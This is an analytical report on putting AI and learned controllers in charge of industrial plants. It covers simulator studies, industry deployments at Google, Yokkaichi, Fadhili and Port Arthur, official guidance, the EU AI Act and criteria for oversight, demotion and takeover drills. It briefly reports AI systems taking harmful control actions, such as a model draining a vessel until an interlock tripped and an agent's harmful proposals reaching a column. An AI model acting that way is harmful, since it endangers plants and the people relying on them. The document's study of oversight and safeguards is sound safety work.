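Experiments in a simulated control room come closer to a plant operator's work. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, asked 47 graduate students of chemical engineering to handle faults in a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. One group had written procedures on a screen. The other also had an AI system that named the likely cause, listed the steps to take and gave an exact value for the controller. (The paper gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.)

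Each participant went through three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, automatic control of a tank's pressure failed and the participant had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a temperature controller failed and a flood of alarms followed.

The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported less workload, but consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, which is how well people understand what is happening and what will happen next. This result contradicts the increased awareness mentioned in the paper's abstract. Eye-tracking showed that participants with AI concentrated on its suggestions rather than the procedures.

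During the alarm flood, the AI group became less accurate and reported a heavier workload. Abbas and colleagues suggest either fully automating the response in such cases or leaving it to the operator, because people struggle to follow precise, constantly changing advice while alarms are sounding.

The experiment does not show whether operators would catch bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as ideal for these scenarios, so participants generally did better by following them. Measuring how often operators catch bad advice would require including harmful suggestions. The design did include one automatic check: a second model calculated a plausible range for each setting, and if the AI's exact value fell outside that range, the operator saw only the range.

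Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed 92 participants using four versions of the same simulator (*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). Several people with the AI system didn't notice its suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the written procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI.

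Other problems had little to do with AI. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to focus only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. Amazu and colleagues report these observations mostly without counts. Their participants were mainly students with an hour of training, and experienced operators might do better.

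### Must people handle abnormal situations?

The usual argument for keeping an operator is that automation can manage normal conditions but people have to deal with the unexpected. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The study used large reasoning models, which are language models that do extra reasoning before they answer. They had no training for the task and only the information an operator would have.

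The model could change setpoints within limits, switch on protections that engineers had already designed, start one of four approved procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown. It could not move valves directly. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for changes to setpoints or protections, simulated the next six hours. The model could use the same simulator to test an action before proposing it.

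Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time, for 39 runs. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five would trip the plant under its basic controllers, and three required a change in product that those controllers couldn't follow. A run counted as a success if the plant was still operating within its hard limits after 48 hours.

| Who responded to the situation | Runs that stayed within limits |
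|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 24 of 39 |
| Conventional advanced controller designed by an expert | 39 of 39 |
| Fixed table of responses to alarms | 39 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, with high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, with low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 |

The four reasoning-model set-ups tripped the plant in 3 of 156 runs. In one of these, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its interventions drained a vessel until an interlock stopped the plant. Across all four set-ups, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, and of those 42, only the GLM-5.2 run ended in a trip.

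The fixed table did as well as the best reasoning models because switching on protections that the basic controllers had left off could solve every dangerous scenario. The models were better at diagnosis. Of the 15 runs where the basic controllers would have tripped the plant, Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort named the right cause in all 15, and the table did so in two. The scoring was generous, since one correct diagnosis among several attempts was enough.

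The models also depended on what their summary of the plant included. In all three runs of one scenario, Claude Sonnet-5 ignored a product that was far from its target. After Alhazmi added the difference between the target and the actual product to the summary, the model corrected the product every time. Human operators can also miss a problem if their screens leave out the relevant information.

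Alhazmi concludes that a reasoning model can manage abnormal situations without a human in the loop. The study supports this for the simulated cases, but it didn't compare the models with human operators, so it doesn't show that they are better or safer than people. All 39 runs succeeded, but even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The runs came from only 13 scenarios, which further weakens the evidence.

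None of the scenarios included an artificial sensor or actuator fault, or a problem that no existing protection could address. RISE's simulated sawmill did include a drifting moisture sensor, and none of the tested AI models identified it. Alhazmi acknowledges that an operator's familiarity with a particular plant matters most when the plant stops behaving like its model.

The results weaken the claim that people must always handle abnormal situations. If engineers can anticipate a fault and design a response, automation may handle it, and a simple table may be enough. Neither this study nor the formaldehyde experiments show whether people or automation would do better with unanticipated faults. Giving such faults to an operator is reasonable only if the operator has the time and skill to deal with them.

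### Approving every action or supervising

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that people who must approve every action start rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions, while people who supervise a controller must stay vigilant, and their vigilance fades.

| | Approving every action | Supervising and overriding |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The old setpoint stays | The new setpoint takes effect |
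| Typical lapse of attention | The operator approves without checking | The operator doesn't notice a bad action |
| Cost of a slow response | A useful correction arrives late | A harmful action continues |
| Effect on skill | Some practice in judging proposals, little in controlling the plant | Little practice in either |

Keeping the old setpoint is not always safer. If a building is warming quickly and the controller proposes colder water, a delayed approval could leave the rooms too hot. Engineers should therefore decide which setting applies if nobody answers. It may be the fallback controller's choice rather than the last approved value.

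An operator who approves each action separately can also miss harm that builds up gradually. They might accept eight successive half-degree increases because each looks harmless, and end up with water 4 degrees warmer. Alhazmi's software check had the same weakness, and two of the three trips followed a series of actions that each passed it. A supervisor looking at a whole day's trend is more likely to notice such a pattern, if the display shows it.

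Plants can combine the two arrangements by letting the controller make small changes under supervision and requiring approval for large or unusual ones. The operator then has fewer proposals to review and can spend longer on each.

Supervision works only if the operator can step in before the harm occurs. Suppose an alarm sounds at 26°C, the limit is 27°C, and the building warms by 1.5 degrees an hour. The operator has 40 minutes. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If the operator here needs 20 minutes to do the same, 20 minutes remain, which may be enough to lower a setpoint but not to restart a chiller that must stay off for two hours.

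If refrigerant pressure can reach its limit in two minutes, we can't expect a supervisor to diagnose the cause in time. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

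## What plants have adopted and what official guidance asks

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, which operators checked and entered by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned from the system, for example that it can be better to spread the cooling load across more machines. But the operators found that following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Google therefore gave the software direct control.

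### Direct control at Google

By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, like BCOOLER, it uses readings from thousands of sensors to select an action. The software runs in the cloud, and the data centre's local control system checks each action before applying it.

Google lists eight safeguards. The software discards possible actions whose forecasts are uncertain. The cloud and local systems then check the chosen action against separate sets of constraints before it takes effect. Google continuously monitors the controller for violations and keeps the cloud in constant communication with the site. If the controller violates a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The old rules serve as a backup, and a human override, the only safeguard that depends on an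 operator noticing a problem and acting on it, always takes priority.

Google also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Gamble and Gao report that the controller's improvement over past performance, measured in kilowatts per ton of cooling, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They attribute the growth to additional data, which rose from about 12 million training examples to more than 80 million over the same period.

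The baseline was the data centres' historical performance before AI control, so the comparison has the weaknesses of any before-and-after study. The seasons could also explain some of the growth in savings. One of Google's operators praised the controller for exploiting winter conditions to make colder water, and Google's graph plots a trailing average from September 2017 to July 2018. For example, a controller that never improves might save 10% in warm months and 40% in cold ones. If it started in September, its average saving would rise from 10% after one month to 28% after ten months, six of them cold.

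The 30% saving also applies only to cooling. If cooling used a tenth of a data centre's electricity, the whole site would save 3%. The later BCOOLER trials in other buildings, which alternated daily between the new and old controllers, found savings of about 9% and 13%.

It is doubtful that Google's system uses reinforcement learning, though people often cite it as a success for the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes reinforcement learning as estimating the long-run value of decisions from sampled experience. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and both the system they describe and BCOOLER operate more like model predictive control.

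### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The learned controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, sets the positions of two valves directly, while Google's and BCOOLER's controllers mostly choose settings for other equipment to follow.

The valves belong to a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant when the project began, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The column's liquid level has to stay steady and its product pure while it uses as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that conventional controllers couldn't manage this when the weather changed, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The article covers a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at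 ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

The controller learned on a simulator of the column. According to a joint statement with JSR (Yokogawa, 2022), engineers then used past records to check whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they ran it on live data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions.

For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. If it made a recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have seen about 17,500. The companies' accounts don't include how many the operators rejected, or why, although that information would help other plants decide how long such a stage should last.

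The controller then ran the column by itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura says nobody had to take over and all the product met its specification. Rules limited the controller's actions, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks. By the rule of three, 35 days without a failure is compatible with a rate of up to about 31 failures a year, so the trial was much better evidence of ordinary performance than of safety.

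Operators were less comfortable during the trial than the statistics suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee of the plant recalls that operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't considered. They had a way to stop it but felt they should ask first. The calls also show why operators' approval is a limited test of a controller, which can improve on their methods only by doing something they wouldn't have done.

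ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it had reduced steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. For example, if a column used 100 tonnes of steam a day, 20 of them for this purpose, a 40% reduction would save 8 tonnes, or 8% of the total. The companies don't say which months they compared or whether they adjusted for feed and output.

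Yokogawa has also given conflicting accounts of how well the controller coped with changes to the plant. Its 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later case study says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If so, the new version ran during the following year, and that year's results are weaker evidence that the original could handle a modified plant.

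Sakura says the controller has run for more than four years without problems related to the model, the longest record among these cases. If the controller and the plant stayed much the same, four years without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. That limit is far lower than the 35-day trial could give, but it does not rule out a serious failure once in ten years.

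The fallback may have become weaker during those years. Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for these valves normal operation meant frequent manual adjustments. Operators who haven't made them since 2022 may have lost the skill, and new operators may never have learned it. The plant's safety systems can still prevent an accident, but they can't keep the column running efficiently.

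### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa also supplied the learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant, using the same learning method as at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2025) says it trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and kept the plant's existing safety functions.

The reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power are Yokogawa's initial results, announced while it was still carrying out a detailed evaluation. Yokogawa also reports fewer manual interventions despite changes in outdoor conditions, but doesn't say which period or control method it compared against. An Aramco executive praises the project in the same announcement but gives no figures.

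Engineer Live writes that the controllers derive their strategies "without predefined models". That can be true of the learning method, but engineers still had to build a model of the plant for the simulator. An effect missing from the simulator would also be missing from the controllers' training. Yokogawa claims only that its controllers can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

### Honeywell's operations assistant

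Honeywell, an American supplier of control systems, took a more cautious approach with its Experion Operations Assistant. The software forecasts problems and suggests responses, but an operator decides what to do. TotalEnergies tried it at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest part of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke.

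In Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024), Cesar Bravo, who directed Honeywell's AI products, explained the design as "human-autonomy teaming", in which the software helps operators make better decisions instead of replacing them. The software searches past records for similar alarms and the actions that resolved them, which could save an inexperienced operator from searching logbooks. Honeywell's sales brochure, *Experion Operations Assistant*, adds that the actions of control room operators determine process safety. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* notes that conditions in coking units change quickly and leave little room for error.

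These are reasonable grounds for keeping an operator, but they aren't evidence that advice produces better results than direct control. The past records are also confounded, because some alarms might have cleared regardless of what the operators did.

The brochure describes an additional check in which an expert or senior operator approves the software's analysis and recommendations before other operators see them. Doing this during an incident uses up some of the warning time. If the reviewer approves the advice beforehand, the operator on duty still has to judge whether it fits the situation.

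In the first pilot, the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm, according to Honeywell (2025). The announcement doesn't give the number of missed events or false warnings. Because operators acted on the warnings, it is unclear whether all five events would otherwise have happened. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives a shorter average warning of 5–10 minutes for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

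Honeywell is now moving towards direct control. In June 2026, it introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. The platform has a proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in the United Arab Emirates, but Honeywell (2026) describes its "potential" to improve efficiency, not measured savings. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* lists the operations assistant as one of the platform's features. Trend's *Honeywell launches Forge Cognition AI platform for building management* reports that Honeywell has also announced a product for buildings that lets customers choose manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous operation. The advisory design may therefore be a stage in the company's plans and not a lasting judgement about what AI should do.

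### What separates the cases

The table compares the four plants. The entries on reversibility are general engineering judgements, because the companies don't report how quickly each plant could recover from a bad action.

| Plant | Pace | Can operators undo a bad action? | What takes over | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | A new action every 5 minutes | Usually, if they act before equipment overheats | The old automatic rules | Google's comparison with past performance |
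| Yokkaichi column | Valve changes about every 15 minutes under manual control | They can restore the level, but not product already spoiled | Operators adjusting valves by hand | The companies' comparison with manual control, and four years of use |
| Fadhili gas plant | Continuous process, with no published control interval | Often, but not gas that has already left the unit | The existing control system | Yokogawa's initial results, with no stated baseline |
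| Port Arthur coking unit | Warnings about 12 minutes before an alarm | Not always, because coke can build up inside equipment | The operator is already in control | Five forecast events, with no count of false warnings |

The kind of decision involved explains better than speed alone which plants kept an operator in the loop. The coking unit has the advisory system even though it leaves people little time to think. At Google and Yokkaichi, the controllers make the same few choices many times a day, with a goal that engineers can measure. Honeywell's assistant deals with occasional faults that may have different causes and call for different responses, so it is harder to specify every acceptable action in advance.

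Direct control also suits Google because an unsuitable water temperature does little harm if the old rules, which serve as the fallback, can correct it promptly. Unlike operators' skills, those rules don't fade with disuse. Yokkaichi has a better operating record, but its fallback depends more on people. There is less published evidence for Fadhili than for either, although its controllers run a core process.

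All the performance figures come from companies that built, sold or bought the systems. Those companies have more reason to publicise a success than an abandoned trial, so these four cases can't show how often such projects fail.

### The 2025 joint guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It offers operators of critical infrastructure voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

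The agencies advise operators to "limit active control" of this infrastructure by AI when no human is in the loop, but they don't prohibit such control or specify how much is acceptable. In its own summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions". By that wording, an operator might have to approve shutting down a hospital's only chiller but not changing its water temperature by half a degree.

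One reason given for the limit is that AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements. But an operator's approval adds further delay, so this is a better reason to use conventional automatic control than to add a person.

The agencies are firmer about language models. They say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information. The language models in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant made such decisions, mostly successfully, but with fixed checks in place and no faulty sensors. An assistant such as Honeywell's leaves the decision to the operator, but the agencies also warn that false information can lead operators to make unsafe decisions.

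The fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes. The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for safety and warn that problems with an AI that directly influences control can escalate before an operator notices them. They recommend that plants keep an inventory of AI components, record each component's inputs and outputs, and define safe operating bounds. When AI is changing the control logic, a safety threshold or an independent sensor can trigger human intervention. Plants should also plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails, and add such failures to their emergency procedures.

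Engineers can turn some of this advice into tests. For example, the agencies ask operators to compare false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose a problem occurs in one of every 1,000 five-minute periods, and a warning system catches 90% of problems but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other periods. In 1,000 periods, it gives about 0.9 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so about 8% of its warnings are correct. This percentage can't be calculated from Honeywell's published figures.

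A drill can check whether a plant returns to its non-AI controls when the AI's performance falls below a threshold. The agencies recommend such thresholds but leave the values to each plant. In a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance, they do give numerical targets, including a 25% reduction in downtime and a 15% reduction in maintenance costs. Those targets can help a plant judge whether the system is useful, but a plant that lets AI control equipment also needs limits on the harm the AI can do.

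The agencies advise operators to start on test equipment, move to more realistic systems and enter production only after sufficient testing, which resembles what Yokogawa did. They don't say how long each stage should last or what failure rate should stop the process.

Official guidance favors sending plant data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the control network. This suits forecasting and advice, but it would rule out some designs for direct control, because a cloud controller such as Google's has to send commands back. A plant following this guidance would probably run its controller on site.

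### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, but its oversight rule covers only high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Using AI in one of these sectors doesn't by itself make a controller high-risk.

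The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the system to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres.

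Under this definition, an AI system that shuts a gas valve when pressure rises too far would probably qualify. A controller that only saves energy in a data centre is less likely to qualify, especially if independent equipment prevents overheating. But if its failure could cause a fire, the operator would find it harder to argue that it isn't a safety component. The Yokkaichi column would fall outside the infrastructure category even if it were in Europe, because making synthetic rubber isn't one of the listed sectors. AI in some regulated products can also be high-risk under a separate part of the Act.

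Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect unusual behaviour, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

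Article 14 does not require an operator to approve each control action. Having a person supervise the controller can satisfy it, provided that person can really intervene. The article requires two-person confirmation only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data.

The requirement to stop safely is the easiest part to test. Engineers can stop the controller in different conditions and check whether the plant stays within its limits. They have to test the plant as well as the software, because stopping the program leaves every valve where it was, and at Yokkaichi someone would soon have to adjust them by hand. A fair test would also check whether operators feel free to stop the controller without phoning a manager.

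Most of the other requirements leave more room for interpretation. A company can train its operators about automation bias and still have operators who approve nearly everything. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of bad actions they must catch or a maximum number of decisions they may review per hour.

The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new dates.

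### Functional-safety standards

Functional-safety standards set more precise targets. The general standard, IEC 61508, assigns protective functions a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 2 means the probability that it fails when needed is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Engineers usually support a claim about a protective device's probability of failure on demand by analysing its parts and design as well as testing it. Such analysis is difficult for a neural network because nobody can list all the ways it might respond wrongly. With independent tests alone, engineers would need about 300 realistic demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below 1 in 100. SIL 3 would require about 3,000. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 or above.

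The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functional safety. It classifies uses of AI by how they could affect a safety function and AI technologies by how well existing safety methods apply to them. An AI system that performs a protective function needs much stronger assurance than one that engineers have separated from that function. The report offers guidance but doesn't set requirements that a plant can certify against.

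CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment. The European standards they recommend cover cybersecurity, so a controller that meets all of them could still operate equipment incorrectly.

For most learned controllers, the more useful standard is IEC 61511, which covers protective systems in the process industries. It requires enough separation between ordinary control and safety systems that a fault in the control system can't compromise the safety system. It also forbids designers to assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they build it to the standard.

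Engineers designing the interlocks for a controller such as Yokogawa's must therefore assume that it will make a dangerous mistake at least that often, however well it has performed. Demonstrating a lower rate from operation alone would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure, and the Yokkaichi controller has run for just over four.

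## Criteria for closing the loop and for reopening it

Few plant operators can wait decades for a reliable count of dangerous failures, so they have to judge a learned controller on other evidence. The six criteria in this section are based on the ways such controllers fail.

| Criterion | Evidence that satisfies it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned what its actions do | Deliberately varied actions show that each important effect has the right sign and roughly the right size in all the conditions the controller will meet | A low holdout error |
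| Engineers can measure the benefit on this plant | A randomised comparison with the old controller, with a fixed end date and a confidence interval | A before-and-after figure, or savings at another site |
| Errors are reversible or contained | Tests or calculations show that the plant recovers from the worst action the limits allow | A list of limits that nobody has tried to break |
| The fallback works | Successful handovers from the hardest states the learned controller can create | Years of good service before the learned controller arrived |
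| Faults come to light before they do harm | Timed tests with artificial faults | An alarm on the control screen |
| The human check has a known catch rate | A count of how many known bad proposals operators catch during ordinary work | A log of the proposals they rejected |

The second criterion matters even when no run fails. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI agent that supervised a simulated distillation column through its ordinary controllers. All 50 runs finished without a failure, but the agent made the same kind of harmful proposals that a safety gate had corrected in another set-up. This time the proposals reached the column, and counting failed runs would not have revealed them.

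### Time to detect a fault

For the fifth criterion, engineers can borrow a measure from functional safety. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines process safety time as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. A common rule of thumb is that the protective response should take less than half this time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, considers the one-half figure somewhat arbitrary. The margin has to allow for sticking valves and fouling sensors, and some equipment slows down much more than other equipment. The rule allows for a response that gets about 7% slower every year for ten years.

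Suppose a plant normally supplies water at 44°F and harm begins at 52°F. A faulty controller that can raise the setpoint by 2°F every five minutes reaches 52°F 15 minutes after its first wrong move. If the plant takes 12 minutes to detect the fault and restore the old setpoint, it has only three minutes to spare, and a few years of fouling could make it too slow. With steps of 1°F, the faulty controller needs 35 minutes. The same 12-minute response then meets the rule of thumb, and would still be in time if it took twice as long.

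### Which criteria can give way

Before the controller acts at all, even for an hour's experiment, its errors must be contained and a fallback must be working. For lasting control, engineers must also know the effects of the controller's actions and have measured a benefit. These two criteria don't apply to trials, because engineers need trials to learn the effects and measure the benefit.

A plant can relax the other two criteria if it accepts tighter limits, such as the smaller steps in the water example. A plant with strong automatic safeguards can do without a human check, and often should under the earlier rule for the value of review. But if its safety case relies on an operator, the plant can count only the share of bad actions that the operator has been shown to catch, and should count none if that share hasn't been measured.

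If the controller could cause death or serious injury, a safeguard independent of it has to prevent that harm, no matter how much the controller saves.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among its criteria for automating software security because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". This holds for plants too, as long as engineers ask whether they can reverse the result as well as the action. An operator can reopen a valve in seconds, but reopening it won't restore a spoiled batch.

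### The A-CPES framework

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for AI agents that help run energy systems. The agents use language models to decide which calculation to run, call other software and turn the answer into operating orders. Under this framework, how closely people should check an agent depends on how much information from different parts of the system a decision needs, how hard an error is to physically reverse, and how much time people have to react.

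For plans that take hours or days, a person can examine every result. For decisions every few minutes to every few hours, a person approves the work at chosen checkpoints. For actions that follow within seconds or minutes, people set limits and the agent asks them to decide only when its action would exceed those limits. Zhang and colleagues keep agents out of faster loops, because engineers need equipment there that behaves the same way every time and that they can test before installation.

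These criteria help decide where to put the person, but they don't establish whether the model has learned what its actions do or whether it improves on the old controller. A plant therefore also needs the six criteria in the table.

Zhang and colleagues also require that the evidence for giving a controller more authority come from rare operating conditions rather than accumulated running hours. Suppose a controller fails on one in ten days above 38°C, and the site has five such days a year. It has a 59% chance of running for a year, or 8,760 hours, without a failure. If engineers tested it under the conditions of 30 such days, it would have only a 4% chance of passing them all.

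Freezing a learned controller's weights only partly avoids this problem. The framework confines the problem to agents whose memory keeps changing, on the grounds that a frozen controller stays the same after testing. But the plant around the controller still changes, and a controller that passed every test in April has not been tested in a heatwave.

The framework is a proposal and has not been tested in the field. Zhang and colleagues present its eight failure modes as predictions because the few existing agents of this kind run on simulators. However, power engineers already follow the principle behind the demand for rare conditions. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes grid practice as planning "for adverse regimes, not typical days".

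### Promotion by stages

Most published deployment plans have similar stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes from recorded data through simulation and shadow mode to a limited live trial, and allows full use only after engineers have tested monitoring and switching back to the old controller. A plant should run those tests before the limited trial, because the trial can also go wrong. For liquid cooling in data centres, *LC-Opt* (2025) adds a physical test rig before shadow mode and starts live control on non-critical equipment.

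| Step | Evidence for taking it |
|---|---|
| From shadow mode to advice | The controller finishes on time, copes with missing readings, passes sensitivity tests and proposes nothing forbidden. Engineers can explain where it disagrees with the old rules. |
| From advice to a narrow envelope | Randomised trials of accepted advice show effects of the right sign. The local system has blocked deliberately forbidden commands, and the fallback has taken over successfully from several difficult states. |
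| From a narrow envelope to a wider one | A switchback experiment shows a benefit. The controller has handled rare conditions, real or artificial, and each crew has passed a takeover drill. |

Engineers should widen one limit at a time so they can tell which change caused a problem. They can also grant authority separately for each setting and season. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) takes a similar approach to software agents, which gain autonomy one skill at a time. An agent can't expand its own autonomy, and every expansion requires evidence and a recorded decision by a person.

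A timetable is a poor substitute for this evidence. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes one for software that repeatedly changes an industrial control system's configuration to hinder attackers. After 14 days in shadow mode, the software makes cautious changes for another 14 days and moves to full operation if 5,000 changes pass without a violation. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a violation rate as high as one in about 1,700 changes. At the planned rate of one change every two to ten minutes, this could mean a violation every two to twelve days. The 5,000 changes also occur within two weeks, with safety margins twice as wide as in full operation.

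ENEOS Materials had a better reason to move between stages at Yokkaichi. Control Global reports that engineers returned the controller to training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. The 35-day run that followed took place in midwinter. Over the next year, the controller operated through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed, which tested it far more than another 35 days of January weather would have.

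### Demotion and takeover drills

A controller should lose authority more easily than it gains it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, lets any team member demote a system without formal approval. Operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI; under such a rule, they could have stopped it without asking. The framework also demotes a system when too few people are available to check it, which could apply to a short-staffed night shift.

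| Trigger | What it puts in doubt | Where the controller goes | What restores its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed equipment | The learned effects and the limits | A narrow envelope, or shadow mode if the change affects a safety limit | New tests of the affected actions |
| A retrained model | Every result from the old model | Shadow mode | The same fixed tests, and a comparison of its choices with the old model's |
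| An unexplained override | The sensors and the list of constraints | Advisory mode for the setting concerned | An explanation, and a new constraint if one was missing |
| A failed takeover drill | The fallback and the human check | Advisory mode, with regular practice in manual control | Successful drills by every crew |

Retraining causes the most difficulty in practice. BCOOLER was retrained daily, and a plant can't run a three-month trial of each day's model. It can instead approve the retraining procedure and require every new model to pass automatic tests before it replaces the old one. If the new model's choices differ sharply from the old one's, an engineer should examine them before the replacement. Big changes to the inputs or the network require a new trial.

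Anyone reviewing an override should consider why the operator made it. If the operator lowered the setpoint for a conference, the controller can keep its authority, but a note such as "didn't look right" may mean the operator noticed a failing sensor. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns computer networks, describes a review of override patterns that may lead to the agent's demotion. In a plant with few overrides, even a single unexplained one should be investigated.

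Demoting the controller unnecessarily costs little when the fallback is good. Suppose the controller saves 25 kW and electricity costs €0.15 per kilowatt-hour. A week under the old rules then costs €630 in lost savings. If a real fault would cost €50,000 and a week is long enough to find it, demotion saves money on average even if only one in 79 is justified. A weak fallback can make demotion more costly, so unless the fault is urgent, staff should time the demotion for conditions the fallback can handle.

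Zhang and colleagues propose a takeover drill in which managers withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can take over within the time the process allows. The drill can detect a loss of skill among staff, which the agent's own performance figures would not show.

A useful drill starts from a state that the learned controller commonly creates, such as a building with heat stored in its walls. Some drills should also include a failed sensor. Each drill should continue after the software is switched off, until the plant is running acceptably. A few successes prove little, since five passes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 24 out of 24 with a rate of up to 12%. If four crews split those 24 drills equally, each crew has been tested only six times.

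### Chiller setpoints every five minutes

A hypothetical office building has two chillers, and a learned controller proposes a chilled-water setpoint every five minutes. Random changes to the setpoint have shown how it affects power use. In a 90-day switchback trial, the controller saved 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 12%. The rooms are at 24°C and would warm by 1.5°C an hour without cooling, and the limit is 27°C. The old rules can correct a bad setpoint within 20 minutes.

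The controller should adjust the setpoint without operator approval, because the rooms have a two-hour margin and no operator can usefully review 288 proposals a day. An operator should monitor the trend and report missing constraints.

The controller shouldn't be free to stop a chiller, though, because the two-hour wait before a restart would use up the whole margin. Stops happen only a few times a day, so fixed rules or an operator can handle them. Because the trial took place in spring, the plant should run on the old rules above the trial's highest outdoor temperature until the controller has worked through hot weather.

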